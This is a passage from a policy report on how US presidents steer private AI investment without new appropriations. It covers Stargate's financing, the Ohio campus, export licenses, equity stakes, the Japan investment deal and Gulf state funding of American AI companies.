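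In effect, Nvidia's shareholders took on a risk that a federal guarantee would have put on taxpayers. Congress did not have to approve the arrangement, and no federal budget office had to estimate the likely loss.

But the risk has not been spread very widely. SoftBank controls SB Energy and is a major investor in OpenAI. OpenAI owns shares in SB Energy, which has promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services. Nvidia has committed $3 billion to SB Energy on top of the guarantee. *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing* (Basil, 2026) reports growing concern about such circular deals between Nvidia and its customers. If OpenAI could not pay its rent to SB Energy, then SB Energy, SoftBank and Nvidia could all lose money together. They might then press the federal government for the kind of rescue that Sacks had ruled out, and Congress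 would probably have to vote on it.

Investors were still wary in the autumn of 2026. SB Energy had hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion by selling shares to the public, perhaps as early as September, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might wait until the following year. Oracle faced questions about how much its OpenAI contract would cost. In November it raised $20 billion, about half in stock and half in debt, and declared the contract fully funded. Its financing included credit from suppliers.

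The money will probably also arrive later than Son hoped. He told Trump the goal was to reach $500 billion "within your term," which ends in January 2029. OpenAI expects construction in Ohio to last through 2032, with the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity ready in 2028. SB Energy advertises a backlog of $439 billion, but most of that is future rent. The company estimates that the construction needed to earn that money will cost $176 billion over about six years, and most of the work had not begun by November 2026.

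### A national program or a commercial project

One could reasonably call Stargate a national program that Congress never voted on. The president announced it, promised to use emergency powers to help it, and presented it as part of a race with China. OpenAI said it would provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies." A legislature would normally expect to vote on a strategic capability at that price. Congress set no spending ceiling and attached no conditions, and the public learns its terms mainly from stock market filings and leaks.

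On the other reading, Stargate is a commercial project that a president endorsed. Companies like to announce investments beside a president, who likes to take credit for them. The flattery at the White House and the language about national security, which companies often use when they want permits, are weak evidence of who was in charge.

A better test is who can change the project's aims or stop it. Oliver North had such control in the Contra affair, because he directed the Enterprise's spending and flights even though private citizens owned it. Trump is not known to have comparable control over the Texas sites. He said the companies were choosing the locations. OpenAI controls the design in Milam County, and the companies negotiated the leases.

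The project's setbacks suggest even more strongly that the state was not directing it. The joint venture Trump announced stalled because its partners quarreled, and the reports mention no White House order to restart it. Lenders stopped OpenAI's plan to build for itself. If the state had been in charge, officials would probably have stepped in at one of these points, or at least decided what would replace the original plan.

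State and local governments have had more obvious power over the sites than Congress. For two months in 2026, Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the plant for Stargate Frontier received its permit on November 19. Its earlier permit had covered less than half the power the campus needed. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until new safeguards were in place.

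Local officials could also bargain over taxes. Milam County approved a special tax zone in 2025 but would not consider tax breaks until SB Energy had found a tenant, according to The Real Deal's *SB Energy’s $3B data center bet wants tenants for tax breaks* (2025). Pike County, where the Ohio campus would stand, published draft terms on November 18 and asked residents to comment (Pike County, 2026). SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned buildings, and each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. The county's residents could therefore comment on the terms of public support for an OpenAI campus, a chance Congress never had at the national level.

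These governments can delay a site or make it more expensive, but OpenAI decides what to train there, within whatever its investors and the law allow. By this test, the Texas sites are commercial projects with a presidential endorsement. The government does not seem to be running a program there, so Congress has not lost control of one.

The Ohio campus is harder to classify. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) reports that it will be on federal land and that the US government will own the gas plant beside it. A president who controls a project's land and electricity could probably stop it, and could ask for something in return for letting it continue.

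## How a US president can steer private AI investment without new appropriations

OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio depends on the federal government far more than the Stargate sites in Texas do. It will be built partly on federal land, and Japan is lending money for its power plant because President Trump chose the project under a trade deal. Neither the land nor the loan needed a new appropriation. Presidents control many things AI companies want, including permits, leases, export licenses and tariff rates, and they can ask for something in return.

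The weaker of these powers affect little more than how fast a company can build, while the stronger ones let a president influence what it builds and who may use it. They are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What the president can decide | What Congress did earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and federal land | How fast a data center goes up, and sometimes where | Passed environmental and land-leasing laws |
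| Voluntary accords and partnerships | Whatever the companies will accept | Nothing for the accords; funded the national laboratories |
| Equity stakes | Little, unless the contract adds special rights | Voted the grants that paid for the Intel shares |
| Export licenses | Which foreign customers may buy a chip or use a model | Passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Priority orders and blacklisting | Which orders a supplier fills first, and whom the Pentagon excludes | Passed the Defense Production Act and supply-chain laws |
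| Foreign investment under trade deals | Which projects get the money | Delegated some tariff powers, but approved no investment fund |

### Permits and federal land

On January 14, 2025, Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centers. The companies had to pay for construction and bring new clean power. On July 23, Trump replaced the order with Executive Order 14318, which dropped the clean-power condition. The new order directs agencies to speed up permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not, by itself, trigger a full environmental review.

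Neither president could create new powers by order, so both relied on laws Congress had already passed, such as 42 U.S.C. § 7256, which lets the Energy Department lease out unneeded land at sites it is closing or converting.

In Ohio, the Department of Energy is leasing part of a former uranium enrichment plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord. SB Energy has promised to pay for grid equipment and for faster cleanup of the site. Congress normally funds the cleanup of old nuclear plants through annual appropriations, so the company is adding private money to a federal program. If SB Energy hires the contractors itself, the department receives no money that it would have to deposit in the Treasury. But if the cleanup replaces rent, auditors might object that the department had turned the government's income into extra spending.

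Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* that the government was "leveraging its assets" to win the AI race. As a landlord, the government can refuse a lease or attach conditions to it, but it seldom has a say in what a tenant's computers do. A company that dislikes the conditions can also build on private land, as SB Energy did in Milam County.

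### Voluntary accords and partnerships

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable. He did not need a statute because the accord is voluntary.

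Private requests can have more immediate effects. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) cites a source who said the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. The request concerned access to a finished product and cost the government nothing. An executive order in June had also given officials oversight of new models before their release. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* reports that OpenAI said it would comply.

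A company that refuses such a request may still need a lease or an export license from the same administration, so when a company agrees, it is hard to tell how voluntary the agreement is.

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

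All of these members already hold government jobs, so their own offices' appropriations presumably pay for their time. If the force hired its own staff, it would face congressional restrictions. Annual spending laws have long barred agencies from pooling money to support an interagency group that no statute has approved. Under 31 U.S.C. § 1347, an agency more than a year old needs a specific appropriation or authorization to pay its expenses, though lawyers could dispute whether a task force counts as an agency.

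The Genesis Mission gives officials more influence over research. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for AI-driven science, and to list at least 20 problems to address with it. The order depends on available appropriations, so Congress still votes on funding for the core of the program.

Outside partners can add to that core. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* named Japan the mission's first international partner. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, federal laboratories may also accept and use money, staff and equipment from partners in joint research. A company could therefore pay for much of a project whose aims the department had set. Congress has consented to such arrangements in general, but it would not vote on the amount. The department cannot force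 a company to join, so it would have to choose research the company also wanted.

### Equity stakes

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, just under 10 percent of the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Congress had already appropriated the money, but for grants. About $5.7 billion came from awards that Intel had not yet received under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law meant to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. The other $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips.

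The CHIPS Act does not expressly mention buying shares. The administration can argue that Intel received the money it would have received anyway and that taxpayers got something in return. But Congress approved the grants as part of a program with conditions, and the deal freed Intel from some of them, including a duty to share certain profits with the government. A court would have to decide whether buying shares still served the appropriation's purpose. As with the White House ballroom, a court might never rule on that question, because few people could show that the deal had injured them.

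The stake itself gave the government little control over Intel, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. The government gained more influence over US Steel in June 2025 through special rights in a contract, without buying a large stake. As a condition of letting Nippon Steel take over the company, it received a single "golden share", which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

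In 2026 OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the shares would have been worth about $42.6 billion, almost five times the price of the Intel stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first raised the idea in 2025, according to a source Engadget cites. Under the proposal Ziady describes, other leading AI companies would also give 5 percent, and a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth, would hold the shares.

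People familiar with the talks said a deal might need an act of Congress. The government would not need an appropriation to acquire donated shares, but officials would need authority to accept them, and the dividends would normally go to the Treasury. A fund would need Congress's permission to pay those dividends to citizens.

The proposal could give OpenAI influence over the government as well. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the problem of regulatory conflicts. Officials who restricted OpenAI's products would reduce the value of the public's shares. OpenAI also had a reason to please the administration, which was then limiting the release of the company's next model.

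### Export licenses

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch require licenses for sensitive exports and refuse them on national security grounds. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the H20, a less powerful AI chip, in China in return for export licenses. Nvidia said later that month that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips in a quarter, so the government's share could have reached $750 million. But Beijing discouraged purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the next quarter, which would make the government's 15 percent share about $7.5 million.

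The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports. The justices held that it was a tax because it was set at 0.125 percent of the cargo's value instead of being based on the exporter's use of the port. A 15 percent share of sales looks even less like a payment for services.

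The administration could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, but the company could not sell the chips without a license. The 2018 Act also forbids the government from charging a fee for considering a license application. Nvidia had little reason to sue, because winning might have led to the loss of its license.

In January 2026 the administration found a legally safer method of taking a share of chip sales to China. It opened the way for sales of a stronger chip, the H200, and imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. H200s made in Taiwan were to pass through the United States on their way to China, so officials could collect the government's share as an import duty. The Constitution allows import duties, and a 1962 trade law lets the president impose them on national security grounds.

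Money collected either way belongs in the Treasury, and officials cannot spend it without an appropriation. The license gives them more influence than the money does, because it lets them decide which foreign customers get the chips. Sales to the Gulf states raise the same issue.

Officials have also applied export controls to AI models. According to Ziady, Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026, that the government had lifted controls on its most advanced models after negotiations. Export officials can keep a finished model from foreign customers until the company accepts their conditions, though they cannot tell the company what to train.

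### Priority orders and blacklisting

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress must periodically renew, lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others. Biden used the act's information-gathering powers in a 2023 executive order to require reports from developers of very large AI models. Trump revoked that executive order on his first day back in office.

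The government still has to pay for what it orders, so the Pentagon would need appropriated money. Federal regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms. An AI company could argue that the Act gives the Pentagon priority in buying an existing model but does not entitle it to a different one.

The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Read broadly, this power could let the government assign computing capacity in a private data center to its own work. That would give it much more control over a project's aims than granting the project priority for supplies, but would be much easier to challenge in court.

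The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was largely about whether the government could demand different terms for using Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using two laws Congress had written to keep unsafe suppliers out of government systems.

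Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one unlawful. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed. In his view the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront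 enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

Katsas is right that the Pentagon does not have to depend on a product its maker can alter. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from another company. The designation goes further and stops defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. Trump had separately told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but GSA reversed course after a court order and announced a new Claude agreement in October. Anthropic lost business because of the blacklisting, but the Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted. The blacklisting may have more effect on other companies, which now know they could lose business if they refuse such terms. The executive branch can make that threat without new money from Congress.

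### Japan's $550 billion

Investment pledges made in exchange for lower tariffs give a president more choice over what gets built than any other instrument. In July 2025, Japan promised to invest up to $550 billion in American projects by the end of Trump's term. In return, it got a base tariff rate of 15 percent instead of 25, according to Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US*.

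The *Memorandum of Understanding* that Japan and the United States signed on September 4, 2025, lets the president choose each investment from the recommendations of a committee chaired by the US commerce secretary. American officials are supposed to consult a joint committee with Japan before recommending an investment. Once the president chooses, Japan has at least 45 business days to send dollars to an account specified by a Commerce Department office.

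Japan may refuse to fund a project, but Trump can then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. Japan also gives up the interest portion of its returns until the United States has collected an extra amount equal to the sum Japan withheld.

A separate company holds each investment, and the US government or its appointees will manage that company. The two countries share the profits even though Japan provides all the money. Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a plant that will last at least 20 years, at 6 percent interest. In the first year, the formula gives $500 million for principal and $600 million for interest, or $1.1 billion in total. If the plant earns $3 billion that year, each country first takes $1.1 billion. The United States then gets 90 percent of the remaining $800 million and Japan gets the rest, which brings the US total to $1.82 billion and Japan's to $1.18 billion.

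Mint and the St. Louis Fed both say the United States' 90 percent share starts after Japan has recovered its investment with interest. The memorandum's definitions seem to work more like a loan schedule, in which the higher share starts in any period once both countries have received that period's installment. On that reading, the United States could collect most of a good year's profits long before Japan got its money back.

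Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview, "Whatever Donald Trump wants to build, the Japanese will finance it for him." The projects so far include three large gas plants for AI data centers. The Ohio plant would produce 9.2 gigawatts and cost about $33 billion. NextEra Energy, a Florida power company, would build and run the other two, in Texas and Pennsylvania. Mint reports that the government expects to own all three.

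Only a small part of the money has arrived. Japan's state-owned development bank approved $630 million in loans for the Ohio plant, and private banks will lend another $1.26 billion with Japanese state insurance. The loans total less than 6 percent of the plant's cost. NextEra has received $3.3 billion for its two plants. By comparison, E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* put Japan's backing for one round of energy projects at more than $100 billion. Dennis Wamsted, an energy analyst, doubts that the gas plants will come close to their announced size.

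In October 2026 Japan and the United States added as much as $21 billion for chip factories in New York, as Jiji Press' *U.S. Chip Project Significant for Japan-U.S. AI Edge* reports. Japanese banks have hesitated because of the cost of raising so many dollars. A Japanese government source quoted in The Straits Times' *As Japan pursues a chip-industry reboot, it’s being pressed to build America’s* said the investment was essentially about "buying time" in the relationship with Washington. South Korea has pledged $350 billion of its own, and Enerdata's *South Korea advances USD350bn US investment package with three energy projects* (2026) describes plans for its first energy projects.

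The Ohio campus combines several of these powers, so it is closer to a state-directed program than anything Stargate has in Texas. OpenAI would still decide what to train there. But the memorandum lists artificial intelligence as a sector for investment and does not limit the money to power plants. A president could select a data center, or perhaps even a company that trains models, and put officials in charge of the investment.

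The arrangement is fragile because the memorandum is not legally binding and either country can end it with written notice. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorize the tariffs Trump had used to pressure Japan. Japan was still expected to keep its pledge, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Japan to keep investment pledge to the US after tariff ruling* (2026). Trump could still threaten tariffs under other trade laws, and Tokyo did not want to renegotiate.

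### Whether Congress has already agreed

Defenders of these arrangements can cite a statute for most of them. Congress let the executive branch lease land, license exports and place priority orders, and it can take those powers back. It has also often given presidents wide discretion over money, as with Franklin Roosevelt's $950 million. A president who uses such powers openly may be doing what Congress intended.

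This defense works well for the leases and for ordinary export licensing. It is weaker for Intel, since Congress approved grants, and for Nvidia's 15 percent, which the 2018 Act seems to forbid. It is weakest for Japan's money, because Congress has passed no law that names Japanese loans as a source of funds or specifies what they may be spent on. The power to set a tariff does not obviously include the power to run an investment fund with money that a country offers to avoid one.

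An analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, calls the Japan deal "a second budget outside the law." It argues that the deal violates the Appropriations Clause, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, the Antideficiency Act and the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars agencies from setting up corporations to act for them unless a law specifically allows it.

The administration could answer that Japanese lenders pay the project companies directly, so the money never enters the Treasury. The Supreme Court has held that the Appropriations Clause does not cover money until it does, as Stiff explains. *The Daily Dish*, from the center-right policy institute American Action Forum, predicts that the US share of the profits will go to the Treasury, where Congress would have to appropriate it. But by then the president would already have chosen the projects, and Congress could decide only how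 to use the profits.

The majority in the Iran–Contra inquiry treated foreign gifts as public money once officials had taken control of them, so it would probably have rejected the administration's answer. Under the Japan deal, officials choose the projects, name the bank account and run the companies. Japan's money differs from the Saudi gifts because the deal is public, Japan expects repayment and Congress has not forbidden the projects. These differences make the deal less defiant of Congress than the Contra operation was, but they do not substitute for a vote to approve it.

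The law review article *Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026) describes a wider pattern of pressure. The administration threatened universities with the loss of federal funding, and they agreed to large payments. It threatened law firms with investigations and lost business, and several gave the Commerce Department free services. It then got Japan's pledge by threatening tariffs. Even if Congress had approved each of these powers, it had not approved using them to obtain money or free labor for the president's own projects.

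Taking the powers back is also harder than the defense implies, because a president can veto a law that repeals a delegated power, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress used to write laws that let it cancel certain executive decisions without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such provisions unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*. The emergency powers law that Trump used for his tariffs dates from 1977, when Congress still expected that it could end an emergency by its own vote.

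## Gulf state money in frontier AI

Governments in the Persian Gulf have mostly bought shares in American AI companies, which decide for themselves how to spend the money, whereas Japan lends money for projects that the American president chooses. The main Gulf investors are MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, and two state-owned investment funds, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF). Congress has not voted on these investments, and the Gulf states' assemblies have almost no say over the funds.

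### What the funds own

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), set up MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also controls G42, the country's main AI company, whose chief executive sits on MGX's board.

MGX has backed three competing American developers. It helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion fundraising in February 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). It later joined a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. The $30 billion and $65 billion are totals for all investors, and MGX's share is unclear.

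Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 did not reveal how much Gulf investors owned. A company going public must name shareholders who own 5 percent or more, and no Gulf investor owned that much. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, a stake just below that limit would have been worth almost $75 billion. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put MGX's paper gain at about $20 billion, so its stake was probably worth between $20 billion and $75 billion.

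MGX was also one of Stargate's first shareholders and has invested in several OpenAI funding rounds. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion more. Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues, citing anonymous sources, reported in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round* that funds from the UAE, including MGX, had discussed providing up to $10 billion of it.

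In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI named both MGX and QIA among the investors in a $20 billion round, again without disclosing how much each invested. SpaceX took over xAI the following month, and MGX now counts SpaceX among its investments. QIA has also invested in Anthropic, but its stake is no better documented.

Some of MGX's money comes from outside Abu Dhabi. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina 2026) reported that MGX had raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors, who will expect a return. In October MGX's board discussed selling some holdings so its investors could get cash early.

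Saudi Arabia has put more of its effort into its own company. PIF launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centers and AI models, including one for Arabic. Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026. That November the state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain for $2.6 billion in cash and some of Aramco's own AI and computing assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. PIF kept the other 51 percent. A state infrastructure fund then agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

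Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), gives two possible interpretations of the Aramco deal. Saudi Arabia may be combining its money, energy and industrial demand to support one AI company, or Humain may be struggling to attract private investors, in which case state bodies are only passing the risk among themselves.

Humain plans to sign customers first and then borrow against their contracts. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports a preliminary agreement with the cloud company Nebius and another 50 megawatts of chips reserved for an unnamed American client. Together these would fill about 3 percent of the three gigawatts Humain wants to build by 2030. Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) reports that Humain is also preparing to sell shares to the public while the Saudi government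 tightens its spending.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The Gulf's best-known AI project is a campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled it in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest AI deployment outside the United States and said G42 was leading a group of American partners. Tahnoon controls G42, but Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake also own shares.

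Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster within the campus. G42's partners in it are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and the Emirati company Khazna is constructing the buildings. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that Khazna enclosed the first two buildings within about a year. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that they were almost finished by October 2026. Each has a capacity of 100 megawatts, so together they account for 4 percent of the campus's planned five gigawatts.

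The other 96 percent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus is less certain. During the war between the United States and Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran named the campus as a target. A Khazna executive said in August that the fighting had not delayed construction. A month later, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. Electricity is another constraint, because at full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

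The campus also needs American chips, and Washington has allowed more of them in stages.

| Date | What US officials allowed | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, under a preliminary agreement | 100,000 for G42, the rest for others |
| November 2025 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips | G42 |
| July 2026 | Advanced chips without a license | UAE government agencies, eight US companies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 |
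| April 6, 2027 | The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires unless officials renew it | G42 and Core42 |

The largest change came in July, when Commerce officials moved the UAE into a group of close allies, partly as a reward for its help in the war in Iran. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. In the new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Commerce also promises to look favorably on MGX's applications for chips.

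In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centers. The White House said in 2025 that these would be at least as large and powerful as the ones in the UAE. The UAE repeated its promise of "matching investments" in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which gives no amounts or deadlines.

Core42 is expanding a New York site to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, while 200 megawatts are nearing completion in Abu Dhabi. MGX's investments may well make up the difference. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* lists among them a stake in the American operator Aligned Data Centers. But if buying part of an existing company counts as a match, the UAE could keep its promise without adding much new computing power to the United States.

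### What the investors get for their money

A shareholder in Anthropic gets a claim on its future value but little power over the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the general vote and ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9 percent, so an investor with 5 percent of the ordinary shares would cast only about 2.5 percent of the votes. A separate trust elects most of the board, and the founders can decide who fills the remaining seats, so a Gulf fund could not win a seat without their support. Another class of stock, intended for business partners, has no general vote, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

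Investors can still gain influence because the company may need them again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this risk in a message to employees that Wired published in July 2025. He said Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. The Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, he wrote, and keeping up with competitors would be much harder without that money. He worried that the prospect of future investment would give the investors "soft power." He proposed accepting purely financial investments and refusing other demands.

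Amodei distinguished taking Gulf money from building large data centers in the Gulf, which he considered more dangerous because authoritarian governments could use the computing power for military advantage. The distinction is reasonable, since owning 2 percent of a company does not let a shareholder seize its models. But in Abu Dhabi the same people run both kinds of investment. Tahnoon both chairs the fund that owns shares in Anthropic and controls the company building the data center campus.

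Anthropic's listing gives it another source of money, which should make it easier to refuse such demands. OpenAI is less able to refuse them because it has postponed its own listing until at least 2027 and may get up to a third of its next $30 billion from the UAE.

### What Washington reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell. A 2018 law gave the committee authority over minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology, but only if the investor gains a board seat or observer, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions. An investor with none of these rights is passive, and the committee generally has no authority over the purchase.

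State-controlled investors must notify CFIUS before buying at least 25 percent of the votes in such a company, and in some other cases. The Gulf's stakes in Anthropic are far below that level. The test also depends mainly on an investor's formal rights, so it would not cover the soft power that Amodei described. Congress receives reports on the committee's work but does not vote on individual purchases.

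Officials examine chip exports more closely. When another company in the UAE asks for license-free chips, the commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days. Congress has no formal role in that decision either. The Commerce Department did not have to invite public comment on the July rule, because Congress used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to exempt export controls from the usual procedure.

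Congress has given itself more power over arms sales than over chip exports. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress before a major arms sale, and opponents can then force a quick Senate vote on a resolution to block it. The president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 over sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. But the procedure still gives members advance notice and makes senators take a public position. The 2018 law created no equivalent for ordinary chip licenses.

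Senators have tried to reverse or limit chip exports. In early 2026, Elizabeth Warren and three other Democrats backed a resolution to condemn and reverse the chip agreement with the UAE. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) also lists several bills with Republican sponsors. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before customers in countries of concern. The Senate added it to a defense bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out. The Chip Security Act would require safeguards that make exported chips harder to divert. Warren's statement presents both bills as relevant to the UAE. A third bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, mainly targets China.

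### Who decides in the Gulf

The Gulf's rulers face even fewer checks at home. The UAE's Federal National Council can only advise, and the rulers appoint half its members and select the voters who elect the other half. Saudi Arabia's king appoints all 150 members of its Consultative Assembly, and the crown prince chairs PIF. Qatar held its first legislative election in 2021, for two-thirds of the seats. A referendum in 2024 abolished those elections, and the emir now chooses every member.

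None of these assemblies can realistically stop a fund from buying shares in an AI company, so the funds, unlike Reagan's staff, have no effective legislative vote to evade. The Gulf's rulers have enough income of their own to do without an assembly's taxes, which England's kings did not. Lower Saudi spending limits Humain more than any legislator does.

### The World Liberty stake

Critics of the chip agreements also point to money that went to Trump's family. On January 16, 2025, four days before his inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that the Trumps partly owned. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*, $187 million of the first $250 million was to go to Trump family companies. At least $31 million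 was to go to companies linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, a World Liberty founder and Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

In a separate deal, MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a digital token that World Liberty issues and keeps at a value of one dollar. Some reports, including CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal*, mistakenly describe the $2 billion as an investment in World Liberty itself. World Liberty gained because the reserves backing its tokens earn interest. Sözcü's *Trump ailesinin kripto bankasının arkasında Abu Dabi Şeyhi var*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that $4 billion in reserves earns about $150 million a year. At that rate, $2 billion would earn about $75 million if the tokens stayed in circulation for a year.

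The payments are fairly well documented, but the claim that they bought access to chips is not. A report by the banking committee's Democratic staff counted at least ten decisions that favored the UAE after the investments, but did not establish that anyone had made those decisions in exchange for the money. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) quotes a World Liberty spokesman who called the alleged link "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Trump told an interviewer in November 2026 that he knew nothing about the company and could not tell his sons to stop running it.

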